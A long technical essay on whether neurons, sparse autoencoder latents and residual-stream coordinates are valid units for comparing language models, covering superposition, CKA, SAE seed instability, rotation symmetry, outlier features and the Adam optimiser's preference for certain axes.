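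The one difference between the networks is that they hold different information on some inputs. If f₁ and f₂ are both active with equal strength, a₁ is zero, and network A represents neither of them. Network B loses f₁ and f₃ in the same way. This happens less often when the features are rarer.

Opposed pairs like f₁ − f₂ come from the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, which had linear hidden units and a ReLU only at the output. Suppose a hidden unit h stores f₁ − f₂, and the outputs for f₁ and f₂ are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). When only f₁ is active, −h is negative and the ReLU sets the output for f₂ to zero, so storing the second feature adds no error. The toy networks learned this arrangement over a wide range of sparsities, with exactly two features per hidden dimension.

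The units a₁ and a₂ therefore correspond to the pre-activations of an MLP layer, W_in x + b_in, not to its neurons' outputs. A ReLU neuron that received f₁ − f₂ would output zero whenever f₂ alone was active, so ReLU neurons need other ways to pack features. In one network that Elhage and colleagues trained with ten very sparse features and five ReLU neurons, each feature corresponded to a pair of neurons. Five neurons form ten pairs, and each neuron belongs to four of them. Suppose a second network assigned the ten features to pairs in another order. If the features are independent and have equal variance and equal weights, the correlation between two neurons, one from each network, is 0.25 times the number of features they share. A neuron that shares two of its four features with its best match therefore has a correlation of 0.5 with it, as in the example with linear units.

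### How mixing lowers the correlation between neurons

These calculations follow from a general rule. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and neurons i and j weight them by the lists aᵢ and bⱼ, then

ρ(i, j) = aᵢ·bⱼ / (‖aᵢ‖ ‖bⱼ‖)

The correlation between the neurons is the cosine of the angle between their weight lists. Longon and colleagues use this to work out two cases. In one, a neuron in the first network responds to a single feature, while its partner in the second network mixes n features equally, including that one. The correlation is then 1/√n, which is 0.58 for three features, 0.5 for four and 0.32 for ten. A neuron that responds only to French text would fail the universality test if the other model represented French only through neurons that mixed four or more features equally.

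In the other case, both networks mix features, but in different groups. The first network pairs features 1 and 2, then 3 and 4, while the second pairs 2 and 3, then 4 and 5, and so on. Each neuron shares one of its two features with its best partner, so their correlation is 0.5. For neurons that mix n features equally and share k of them with the same signs, the correlation is k/n. Two neurons that each mix ten features must share more than five for their correlation to exceed 0.5.

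Unequal mixtures lower the correlation much less. Elhage and colleagues describe a packing in which a neuron weights one feature by 2 and another by −½. Its correlation with a neuron that responds only to the stronger feature is 2/√4.25, or 0.97. They also found that many neurons in their absolute-value networks had one primary feature and several weaker ones. Such neurons would easily match neurons in another network that had the same primary features, even if the weaker features were entirely different. Superposition therefore causes a large undercount only if neurons mix features fairly evenly and the mixtures differ between networks.

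The same factor of 1/√n appears when a rotation spreads a direction evenly over several neurons, but the cause there is different. If two layers differ only by a rotation, linear CKA is still 1, however poorly their neurons match. In the four-feature example, linear CKA is as low as the neuron correlations because the two networks differ in which features overlap, and a rotation can't change that.

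### Scores for whole layers

Liu and colleagues prove this for linear CKA and for representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience. Both compare the two networks' tables of similarities between inputs. If a network's activity is y = Az, the inner product of its activities on inputs z and z′ is zᵀAᵀAz′, which depends on the packing only through the matrix G = AᵀA. The diagonal entries of G give how strongly the network represents each feature, and the other entries give how much each pair of features overlaps. Rotating the network's activity replaces A with QA, which leaves G unchanged because QᵀQ = I.

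For many inputs with uncorrelated features of equal variance, both scores approach

Tr(G_a G_b) / √(Tr(G_a²) Tr(G_b²))

Tr(G_a G_b) is the sum of the products of corresponding entries in the two matrices. In the four-feature example, both matrices have four ones on the diagonal. Network A also has entries of −1 for the pairs (1, 2) and (3, 4), and network B has them for (1, 3) and (2, 4). The nonzero entries overlap only on the diagonal, so the numerator is 4. Each matrix has eight nonzero entries, counting each pair twice, so the denominator is 8. The score is again 0.5.

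If two networks choose their packings independently and at random, the score depends mainly on the numbers of neurons and features. Let every entry of A_a and A_b be an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1. With m neurons, each of the n diagonal entries of G is then about m. The diagonals contribute about m²n to the numerator, and the other entries contribute nothing on average because their signs are unrelated. In the denominator, each of the roughly n² other entries has an average square of m, which adds mn². The score is therefore about

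m²n / (m²n + mn²) = m / (m + n)

or roughly m/n if there are many more features than neurons. For 50 neurons and 1,000 features, it is 0.05. Liu and colleagues confirmed the formulas in simulations with 1,000 features, and found that linear regression follows the same trend.

Single neurons would match just as poorly in this situation. Two random lists of 1,000 weights typically have a cosine of about 0.03, and a neuron's best match among 50 would usually be below 0.1. Independent random packing in heavy superposition would therefore produce both few matching neurons and a low linear CKA. A pair of language models with few matching neurons but a high linear CKA would need another explanation, such as packings in which the same features overlap but the individual neurons differ.

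### Recovering the features

The argument that these scores are too low relies on both networks containing the features. Compressed sensing guarantees this if the features are sparse enough and A roughly preserves distances between sparse vectors. The exact form of the second condition, the restricted isometry property, is that for every sufficiently sparse z

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Az‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for some small δ. Longon and colleagues use a version of the theorem that requires δ to be below √2 − 1, or about 0.41. If both networks meet the conditions and an exact method recovers the features from each, the recovered features are the same apart from their order, and permutation matching gives a score of 1.

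For random packings, Liu and colleagues use k ln(n/k) as the approximate minimum number of neurons needed to recover the features, though they note that the true minimum may differ by a constant factor. With k = 8 active features out of n = 1,000, this is about 39 neurons. By that measure, a layer of 50 neurons has enough room for 1,000 features, even though two such layers with the same features would have a linear CKA of only 0.05. If a layer is too small to recover the features, Liu and colleagues count the lower score as real disagreement, because one network may keep two features apart while the other confuses them.

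The four-feature networks don't satisfy the restricted isometry property, because A maps f₁ = f₂ = 1 to zero. They work only because the features are never negative and seldom occur together. How well the features can be recovered also depends heavily on the decoder, the method for reading them back. For two sparse features in one dimension, Shi and colleagues report that every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, while the error of a ReLU decoder approaches zero as the features become rarer. More generally, reading back every combination of k active features with a single linear map requires a number of neurons nearly proportional to k². Methods that search for the sparsest solution require a number proportional to k, up to a logarithmic factor.

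A transformer doesn't run such a search between its layers, and Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that compressed sensing algorithms are in principle much more powerful than one linear map followed by a nonlinearity. So the theorem shows that a layer contains the features, but not that later layers can use them. MLP neurons store existing features and also compute new ones, which takes more room. Shi and colleagues cite a result by Adler and Shavit for certain families of sparse true-or-false tasks. A fixed-depth network that can compute every task in such a family needs more neurons than a layer that only stores the answers. Estimates that treat an MLP layer only as storage may therefore overstate how many features it can handle.

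### Sharing fewer features but scoring higher

Liu and colleagues also simulated pairs of networks that shared only some of their features, and found that these pairs sometimes got a higher linear CKA than pairs with identical features. They call this rank inversion. Each network had 1,000 features, and each pair shared between 70% and 100% of them. One network always had three times the approximate minimum number of neurons, and the other had between one and three times the minimum.

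The random-packing calculation shows that two networks with fewer features in common can have a higher linear CKA than two with identical features. If 50 features in each network are active at once, the approximate minimum is 150 neurons. Two networks with identical features, one with 450 neurons and the other with 150, should have a linear CKA of about 0.20. Two 450-neuron networks that share only 70% of their features should score about 0.22. The second pair should score higher because neither network compresses its features as much as the 150-neuron network does.

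Neuron matching can also score a pair of networks that shares fewer features above a pair that shares more. For example, let network C have the units f₁ − f₂ and f₃ − f₅, where f₅ is a fifth feature of the same kind. C shares only three features with network A from the four-feature example, but their matched units have correlations of 1 and 0.5, an average of 0.75. Networks A and B share all four features, but their average is 0.5. Linear CKA is also higher for A and C, at 0.625.

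Ranking models by how well their neurons match is therefore risky. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger networks often look more alike because they compress their features less. Universal neurons have shown the opposite pattern so far, since GPT2-medium has a lower percentage of them than GPT2-small. The superposition view could explain this if the larger model represents more features per neuron. But without an estimate of how many features each model has, the view is compatible with either trend.

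### Whether seeds arrange features alike

The exact formulas assume that activity is a linear function of the features and that the features are uncorrelated. The m/n result also assumes that the two packings are unrelated. None of these assumptions is likely to hold exactly for MLP neurons in language models. The function σ makes their activity nonlinear, and features of real text often occur together. Liu and colleagues expect their qualitative conclusions to survive correlated features but leave the size of the effect to future work.

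Correlations between features also make it more likely that different networks pack them in related ways. Elhage and colleagues point out that if each model grouped features into mixed neurons at random, researchers could detect those neurons by comparing models. In their toy networks, however, correlations strongly influenced which features shared a dimension. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions, while features that occurred together tended to be perpendicular, or side by side if there was no room for that. If f₁ and f₂ never occur together in the four-feature example but f₁ and f₃ often do, network A's arrangement loses less information than network B's, so training should favour it from any seed.

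In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found a similar influence with more realistic data. They trained small networks to store which words occurred in pieces of internet text. The networks arranged words according to how often they appeared together, so overlap between active features reinforced them instead of acting as noise. This arrangement clustered words with related meanings and was more common when training penalised large weights.

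Stevinson and colleagues provide evidence that networks from separate training runs can end up with similar packings. They trained small classifiers that passed the evidence for several classes through fewer linear units than classes. They looked for adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input that make a network choose the wrong class. In these classifiers, the most effective attack depends on how the class directions overlap, so an attack on one network should also work on another if the overlaps are similar. The success rate of transferred attacks rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' feature arrangements became more alike, and correlations in the input determined those arrangements. But the linear units had no privileged basis, so two networks could have the same overlaps and still differ by a rotation. The result therefore doesn't show that individual MLP neurons would mix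 the same features.

Liu and colleagues raise another objection to their own argument. In the visual system, cells with very similar responses, including cells that respond to faces, recur across individuals and even species. They take this as a sign that some prominent features may reliably get dedicated neurons. Elhage and colleagues found similar evidence in their absolute-value networks. At intermediate sparsity, neurons for the most important features tended to respond to those features alone, while others in the same layer were highly mixed.

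The universal neurons in GPT-2 fit this pattern, since many of them respond to common and useful properties. If each model mixed its features across neurons at random, hardly any neurons would be universal. The superposition view is therefore more plausible in a limited form, in which models dedicate neurons to some prominent features and mix the rest. Any undercount would then mainly affect the less prominent features, which are also harder to identify by reading examples.

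Longon and colleagues say it is unclear whether full-size models mix those remaining features differently, as their toy networks do. They mention evidence that separately trained networks have neurons with similar responses even when nobody can interpret those neurons, which could mean that the networks converge on similar ways of mixing features. If language models do the same, their mixed neurons should match as well, and a neuron without a counterpart would be better evidence that the models have different features.

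## The view that extracted features are no more settled a unit than neurons

If neurons mix features, one can try to separate them with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and compare the latents of two models instead. A third view holds that this still leaves the unit of comparison unsettled, because a model has one set of neurons but no single set of SAE latents. Two SAEs trained on the same activations, with setups identical except for the random seed, can learn dictionaries that differ in most of their entries. A difference between the SAEs of two models may therefore be weak evidence that the models themselves differ.

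This problem is separate from both arguments about undercounting because the differences between the two SAEs come from their training. Both SAEs receive the same activation vectors along the same axes, so there is no rotation between their inputs, and the model's superposition is the same for both.

### Two dictionaries for one model

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, varying only the initial weights. Two such SAEs, each with 131,000 latents and trained on the output of an MLP layer in Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30% of their latents.

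Each latent has an encoder vector (its row of the matrix E) and a decoder vector (its column of D). Paulo and Belrose computed the best one-to-one pairing of the two dictionaries separately for encoder and decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. In Pythia-160M, 42% of the 32,768 latents met this standard. The cosines formed two clusters, one for close counterparts and one for nearly unrelated pairs.

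Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in a typical one still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents are easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model could use that description to predict the latent's activity with 86.5% accuracy. Its alignment with its assigned partner in the other SAE was just 0.10, so a researcher who trained only that other SAE would probably not have found it.

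The overlap also depends on the SAE's design and training. It falls with larger dictionaries and with larger k, the number of latents active at once, and it rises with longer training. ReLU SAEs, which limit activity through a penalty instead of a fixed k, overlap more than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of GPT-2 found that over 90% of latents recurred, but they used smaller ReLU dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between SAEs to the many local optima of the training objective. They conclude that a dictionary is "a pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" and not a complete list of the features the model uses.

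### Larger dictionaries are not the answer

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) varied the size of the dictionary instead of the seed to test whether a large enough dictionary would settle on the true features. They call a set of units canonical if the set is unique and complete and its units are atomic, meaning that none of them breaks down into smaller ones.

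To test completeness, they took latents from a larger SAE and inserted them one at a time into a smaller SAE trained on the same layer of GPT-2. If the reconstruction improved, the latent had added information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it got worse, the smaller SAE already covered that information, and the reconstruction now included it twice. Latents without a close counterpart tended to improve the reconstruction. Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in an SAE with 768 latents.

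To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany. They attribute such combined latents to the pressure to keep few latents active. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with one latent for each colour and each shape uses two of its six latents to describe a blue square, while a dictionary with one latent for each of the nine combinations uses only one. The larger dictionary is sparser, but that doesn't make "blue square" more basic than "blue" and "square". The meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the evidence that latents break down this way is incomplete.

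### What counts as the same latent

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, found far less agreement between seeds than Paulo and Belrose did. They studied three small Gemma and Llama models, both intact and after pruning, which sets some weights to zero. Only 1.1–3.9% of latents matched between SAEs trained on the same model from different seeds. Two latents counted as a match if each was the other's nearest neighbour and their decoder cosine similarity was at least 0.7.

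That rule ignores the encoder, so it is probably no harder to satisfy than the rule that gave 30%. Requiring a one-to-one pairing also seems to matter little, since Paulo and Belrose got almost the same share when they took each latent's nearest neighbour. The amount of training data is a more likely cause, because Borobia and colleagues used 1.5 million tokens for each SAE, compared with 8 billion for Paulo and Belrose's Pythia SAEs.

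Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, provide figures that separate the effect of the data from the effect of the criterion. They trained SAEs on activations of Gemma 2 2B from up to 50 million tokens and compared each with an SAE trained on 500 million. For the BatchTopK type, which applies the limit on active latents to a whole batch of tokens, they found:

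| Training tokens | Encoder and decoder pairings agree on the partner | Both cosines also exceed 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

In the last column, the rate rises thirteenfold with ten times as much data. In the first row, two-thirds of the latents in the same two dictionaries match, or almost none do, depending on whether a match requires similar directions. The looser criterion allows some poor matches. In one example from a ReLU SAE, it paired a latent for the word "average" and nearby statistical expressions with a latent for mathematical formatting and LaTeX code.

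These rates apparently come from SAEs that started from the same weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the latent has the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the starting weights were different. SAEs with different seeds might agree less. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that dictionaries trained on more and more data will converge, but the proof assumes that every best solution contains the same features, which is the point in dispute.

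An average similarity score does not show what fraction of latents match. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report a consistency score of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations and argue that high consistency is achievable. Their score is the average similarity of matched latents. An average of 0.79 could mean that every pair has a cosine of 0.79, so all of them pass a threshold of 0.7. It could also mean that 60% of pairs have a cosine of 0.95 and the rest 0.55, so only 60% pass.

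A more demanding criterion is whether two latents have the same effect on the model. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested this on two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed one latent's contribution from a layer, ran the remaining layers and recorded how the output changed, then did the same with the latent's match from an SAE trained from another seed. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first. Depending on the encoder, layer and dictionary size, 12–70% of matched pairs passed. None did when Li shuffled the matches or used SAEs with random decoder directions.

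Li's formula for comparing two latents at the layer itself shows how lenient a cosine of 0.7 is. The error is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine of the decoder directions, ρ measures how closely the latents' activities agree across inputs, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. The best possible r is cρ, which leaves an error of 1 − (cρ)². To bring this down to a quarter, cρ must be at least 0.87. A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 has an error of at least 0.51 even if both latents are active on exactly the same inputs. On Li's first set of test images, the layer comparison wrongly predicted the effect on the output for at most 1.3% of pairs, so most pairs near the usual threshold are probably not interchangeable.

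### Stable latents and recurring subspaces

A single match rate treats every latent alike. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, instead asked which latents fail to recur and how much they matter. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. For every latent i in a reference SAE, they estimated the probability that it reappears:

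p̂ᵢ = (number of other SAEs with a latent whose decoder cosine with i is at least 0.7) / 95

They call a latent stable if p̂ is at least 0.95, which means a match in 91 or more of the other SAEs, and unstable if p̂ is at most 0.05, or a match in four or fewer. Roughly half the latents were stable and 8–10% were unstable. The average p̂ was about 0.75, so on average about 75% of the latents in one SAE have a match in another. This figure can be compared with the 30% for Llama, but the Llama dictionary was eight times as large and its matching criterion also covered the encoder.

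To measure how much the two groups matter, Gerasimov and colleagues deleted latents from the reconstruction and fed the result back into GPT-2. Unstable latents are active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the researchers deleted four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. Deleting the unstable latents barely affected the reconstruction and only modestly worsened GPT-2's predictions, while deleting the stable ones did much more damage. The automatic explanations of the two groups also differ, with the word "substring" appearing in 39% of those for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones.

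This is plausibly because SAEs are trained to reduce squared error, so every run should find the directions that account for the most variance. The result makes instability less serious, but the deletion test compares only stable and unstable latents, and leaves out the roughly 40% that are neither.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable latents shared some structure across seeds. In samples of equal size, their decoder directions spread over fewer dimensions than those of stable latents. The effective rank, a count of dimensions that gives less weight to those that contribute little, was 59–65% of the full 768 for unstable latents and about 80% for stable ones. The main directions of the unstable latents in one SAE also described the unstable latents of other SAEs well. Some overlap is to be expected, though, since even a random subspace with 60% of the dimensions would contain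 about 60% of the squared length of a typical vector.

Two SAEs can learn different latents that span the same subspace. Suppose one SAE covers a plane with three directions at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another uses 60°, 180° and 300°. Either set can reconstruct any point in the plane with at most two active latents. But the closest directions from the two sets are 60° apart (a cosine of 0.5), so no latent has a match.

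To find out whether trained SAEs behave like this, Gerasimov and colleagues built synthetic data with known features:

1. They created 100 feature directions in 32 dimensions. Eighty were generic. The other 20 were all mixtures of the same two vectors, so they lay in a single plane.
2. They produced each activation vector by choosing eight of the 100 directions and adding them with equal weight.
3. They trained TopK SAEs on these vectors from several seeds.
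4. They compared the resulting latents across seeds and with the true directions.

The SAEs recovered the 80 generic features almost perfectly from every seed. They failed to identify the 20 features in the plane individually, even though those features were also real. Latents for these 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time and matched the true directions poorly, although the subspace they covered was clearly more similar across seeds than expected by chance.

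This partly supports both sides. Two dictionaries may describe the same structure even where their latents don't match, so a low match rate can understate what they share, as a count of matching neurons can. But within such a subspace the choice of latents is arbitrary, as the third view maintains. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic model shows only that this mechanism can cause instability, not that it explains every unstable latent in a language model.

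### More data and crowded neighbours

More training reduces the instability but does not remove it. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents fell and then levelled off at about 8%. Changing the type of SAE had a larger effect. A ReLU SAE with similar sparsity had only 0.3% unstable latents, but it explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK. Latents can also be stable across seeds without being basic units, as would happen if every run learned the same nine latents for coloured shapes.

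Stability seems to depend on what the model has learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply. Automatic explanations of these SAEs' latents could still score well, so a convincing description doesn't guarantee that a latent will recur.

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for signs of stability within a single dictionary. They measured how crowded each latent is by its average decoder cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. More crowded latents were more stable, although they had expected the reverse because a crowded region seems to leave more freedom in choosing directions. Given one stable and one unstable latent from SAEs trained on Pythia-70M, choosing the more crowded one picked out the stable latent 82% of the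 time, compared with 61% when using how often the latents were active.

A crowded latent might appear stable only because it is more likely to have an unrelated latent nearby in the other dictionary. Lim and colleagues checked this by correlating the latents' activities. Stable latents had a median correlation of 0.90 with their matches and a median of at most 0.03 with the second-best candidates, so the matches seem genuine. The finding is hard to reconcile with the synthetic model, where the features packed into a plane were the ones that failed to recur. Crowding by itself evidently doesn't make a latent unstable, though the finding doesn't rule out recurring subspaces for latents that have no match.

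Agreement in their experiments also depended sharply on k. After a billion training tokens, 64% of latents had a match in both of the other seeds at k = 64 and 56% did at k = 128, but only 3.4% did at k = 256. Most latents at k = 256 were never active, but even among the active ones only about 16% were stable. Lim and colleagues caution that all their SAEs saw the text in the same order, which probably makes them easier to match. The same is true of the SAEs of Paulo and Belrose and of Gerasimov and colleagues, so their match rates may be somewhat too high.

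### The same-model yardstick

Every neuron in a model matches itself, so the 1–5% figure for GPT-2 needs no correction for disagreement within one model. SAE latents do need such a correction, because agreement between SAEs trained on the same model can range from about 1% to 75% or more. A match rate between two models' latents therefore means little without the match rate for two SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds.

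In a hypothetical example, a researcher trains an SAE with 10,000 latents on model A, and 2,400 of them (24%) have a match in an SAE trained on model B. The models appear to have little in common. But when the researcher trains a second SAE on model A from another seed, only 3,000 of the original latents have a match in it. The number of matches between models is therefore 80% of the number within model A, so most of the apparent difference could come from the SAEs. If 9,000 latents had matched within model A, the 2,400 matches between models would be strong evidence that the SAEs had found different things in the two models.

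The 80% is not the share of features the models have in common. In the first case, 7,000 latents fail to recur even within model A, so their absence from model B's dictionary is weak evidence that model B lacks those features. The 2,400 matches may also include latents outside the 3,000. A more informative approach would be to estimate p̂ for each latent on model A first, then count how many of the stable ones appear in model B.

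The same-model baseline has to use the same matching rule as the comparison between models, and SAEs of the same type, size and k, trained on the same amount of data. That rule can't rely on decoder cosines, because two models' residual streams need not have the same axes. Comparisons between models usually match latents by their activity, so the same-model baseline should too.

The SAE seeds must also differ in both comparisons, because reusing a seed could overstate how much two models agree. When Borobia and colleagues compared SAEs trained on intact and lightly pruned versions of a model, 50–80% of latents matched, compared with an average of 2.8% for SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds. They take the gap as evidence that their measurements reflect pruning and not the variability of SAE training. But it would be surprising if a model resembled its pruned copy about twenty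 times as closely as it resembled itself. They used seed 0 as the reference for the pruning comparisons, so the paired SAEs may have started from the same weights, which would make them easier to match. Paulo and Belrose raise this concern about work by Balagansky and colleagues, who matched latents between layers using Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that all started from one seed.

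## Whether single coordinates of the residual stream mean anything

Matching the coordinates of two models' residual streams is also risky, because the streams may have different axes. The argument from rotation applies in full to residual streams, but not to MLP neurons. However, it only shows that the architecture allows arbitrary coordinates, and those of trained models are less arbitrary than the architecture allows.

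### Rotating the stream without changing the outputs

Consider a transformer that normalises the stream only by rescaling it to a standard size, and let R be any orthogonal matrix. To rotate the model, as *ARO* describes, one multiplies every matrix that reads from the stream by Rᵀ on the right and every matrix that writes to it by R on the left. Following a token through the network shows that the outputs stay the same:

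1. The token's embedding, the vector that starts its stream, changes from x to Rx.
2. Normalisation divides x by rms(x) = ‖x‖/√d, where d is the number of coordinates. Rotation keeps lengths, so normalisation divides Rx by the same number, and the result is the old normalised vector, rotated.
3. An MLP layer reads this vector through W_inRᵀ. Since W_inRᵀRx = W_in x, every neuron has the same activity as before.
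4. The layer writes through RW_out and Rb_out, so it adds R·MLP(x) to the stream. The new stream is Rx + R·MLP(x) = R(x + MLP(x)), which is the old one rotated.
5. Attention layers, which move information between tokens, compute queries, keys and values from the stream through reading matrices. All of these stay the same, and so do the attention scores, which are dot products of queries and keys. What the layer writes rotates like the output of an MLP layer.
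6. The last matrix turns the stream into scores for the next token. It is a reading matrix too, so the scores do not change.

Queries and keys are more like the residual stream than like MLP neurons, because applying the same rotation to both leaves their dot products unchanged. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) applies a separate rotation to each layer's queries and keys, in addition to the rotation of the stream.

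Without normalisation, R could be any invertible matrix M, because the reading matrices could absorb M⁻¹. With normalisation, suppose M doubles the first of two coordinates. The vector (1, 0) becomes twice as long while (0, 1) keeps its length, so normalisation divides the first by twice as much as before and the second by the same amount as before. Undoing this would take different corrections for different inputs, which a fixed matrix can't provide. R must therefore change all lengths by the same factor, which makes it a rotation, with or without a uniform rescaling.

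RMSNorm, the normalisation layer in Llama and Qwen models, rescales its input and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. The gains act along the axes, but a matrix that reads the result always follows, so the gains can be multiplied into that matrix. The residual stream can then be rotated freely, with the weights adjusted to match, without changing what the model computes. *QuaRot* (2024) merges the gains in this way before rotating trained models. Sweeney (2026) proves in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* that if the gains stay separate, the coordinates can only be reordered or flipped in sign, provided that no two have the same gains in every layer. Sweeney found no such pair in five public models. The function that a model computes may therefore have no preferred axes even though its stored weights do, and training operates on the stored weights.

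LayerNorm, the type in GPT-2, also subtracts the average of the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1), which most rotations would move. Rotations that leave this direction in place are still possible, and the subtraction doesn't single out the coordinate axes. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) rewrites LayerNorm as a subtraction followed by RMSNorm. The subtraction is a linear map, so the matrices that write to the stream can absorb it, which removes the need to keep that direction in place.

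Sweeney checked the reduced symmetry numerically by reordering the coordinates of seven models and randomly flipping their signs where the normalisation allows it. The models' output scores changed by at most 0.00013. When he flipped signs independently in GPT-2, whose normalisation subtracts the average and so breaks that symmetry, the scores changed by 105.8.

The architecture therefore gives no reason to match two streams coordinate by coordinate. If a stream had 1,280 uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance, each would typically have a correlation of about 0.03 with any given coordinate of a randomly rotated copy and about 0.1 with its best match. So a low score is not evidence that two streams hold different information. A score well above what random axes give would be informative, because the architecture would not explain it.

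### Outlier coordinates

Some coordinates in trained models are unusual. *BERT Busters* (2021) reported a few of them in BERT, an early language model, and in several other models, including GPT-2. Disabling them could badly disrupt performance, even though it changed less than 0.0001% of the parameters. The effect varied between models.

Elhage and colleagues asked why such outliers line up with the axes. If a model's axes were arbitrary, a strong feature should be spread across all d coordinates, with about 1/√d of its size in each. They examined a model with 200 million parameters and a 1,280-dimensional residual stream, and counted a value as an outlier if its magnitude was above 6. Over 128 passages of 1,024 tokens, a typical layer had between 20 and 60 coordinates with at least one outlier.

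Because the threshold of 6 is arbitrary, they also used kurtosis, the measure of extreme values that Gurnee and colleagues applied to one neuron's activity over many tokens. Elhage and colleagues applied it to the coordinates x₁, …, x_d of a single token's activation vector:

kurtosis = mean of (xᵢ − x̄)⁴ / [mean of (xᵢ − x̄)²]²

One way to test whether single coordinates of the residual stream mean anything is to compute the kurtosis of each activation vector's coordinates and average it over tokens. If every feature had a random direction, the kurtosis would be 3. A random direction can be drawn by sampling each coordinate independently from a Gaussian distribution and rescaling the vector, because a Gaussian cloud looks the same from every angle. An activation vector would then be a weighted sum of such vectors, and a sum of independent Gaussians is Gaussian, with a kurtosis of 3. The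 model's values were far higher than that, but after a random rotation of the same vectors they were almost exactly 3.

A kurtosis above 3 implies that the axes are special, but a kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule this out, because features could line up with the axes and have Gaussian strengths. A high value also doesn't show how many axes are special. If 1,279 coordinates are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and one coordinate has the value 20, the kurtosis is about 74, even though only one axis is special.

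Elhage and colleagues then tested possible causes of the outliers. They replaced LayerNorm with a version that doesn't subtract the mean and uses one gain for all coordinates, which makes the architecture fully symmetric. The outliers remained and were, if anything, more extreme. They also tested rounding error, since computers store numbers with limited precision and mixing large and small values in one coordinate loses digits. Multiplying a random rotation into every matrix of the trained model changed its prediction error by much less than the difference between models trained from different seeds.

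Rounding might still matter during training, so they trained two more models with fixed random rotations built in. In the "shared rotation" model, every layer applied the same rotation when reading from the stream and undid it when writing. In the "independent rotations" model, every read and every write had its own rotation. Both models learned as well as the ordinary one, and both had a stream kurtosis of almost exactly 3. But inside the layers of the shared-rotation model, the outliers were as pronounced as in the ordinary model when measured along the axes in which those layers computed. The layers of the independent-rotations model had only slight traces of outliers.

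With exact arithmetic, the shared-rotation model would be the ordinary model described along other axes, so that run mainly tests whether rounding in the stream matters, and it evidently doesn't. The run with independent rotations suggests that outliers build up only when many layers store their weights along the same axes. Elhage and colleagues provisionally attributed the outliers to the optimiser, Adam, because it was the strongest remaining operation that treats the axes differently from other directions. They did not rule out a further mechanism.

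### How an optimiser can favour axes

The simplest optimiser, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), changes the weights w by −η∇f(w), where f is the prediction error, ∇f is its gradient and η sets the size of the step. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight i, one of its gradient (mᵢ) and one of its squared gradient (vᵢ), and changes the weight by

−η mᵢ / (√vᵢ + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant. Dividing by √vᵢ gives weights with small gradients relatively larger steps. Suppose the first gradient is (3, 1). SGD moves both weights in the ratio 3 to 1. Adam moves them equally, because on the first step each gradient is divided by its own size. If we turn the axes so that the gradient lies along one of them, Adam moves straight along the gradient, as SGD does. The path that Adam takes therefore depends on the axes.

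Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, studied how much this matters for training. An earlier version of the paper, by Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), proves that SGD has no such dependence. If we rotate the problem, so that the error at w becomes f(Rᵀw), the gradient at the rotated point Rw is R∇f(w). One step of SGD from there leads to

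Rw − ηR∇f(w) = R(w − η∇f(w))

which is the original result, rotated. If the architecture is symmetric too, and the initial weights are Gaussian, SGD has no means of preferring the stream's axes to any others.

Adam's performance depends on the axes it uses. Maes and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model with Adam working in a randomly rotated version of the space of all weights, and training was 16% slower. Rotations that mixed only the weights leading into the same unit did no harm, and rotations derived from the gradients made training faster. The usual axes therefore suit Adam better than random ones but are not the best available. Elhage and colleagues saw no slowdown, but they rotated only the axes of the residual stream, while Maes and colleagues mixed weights from all layers.

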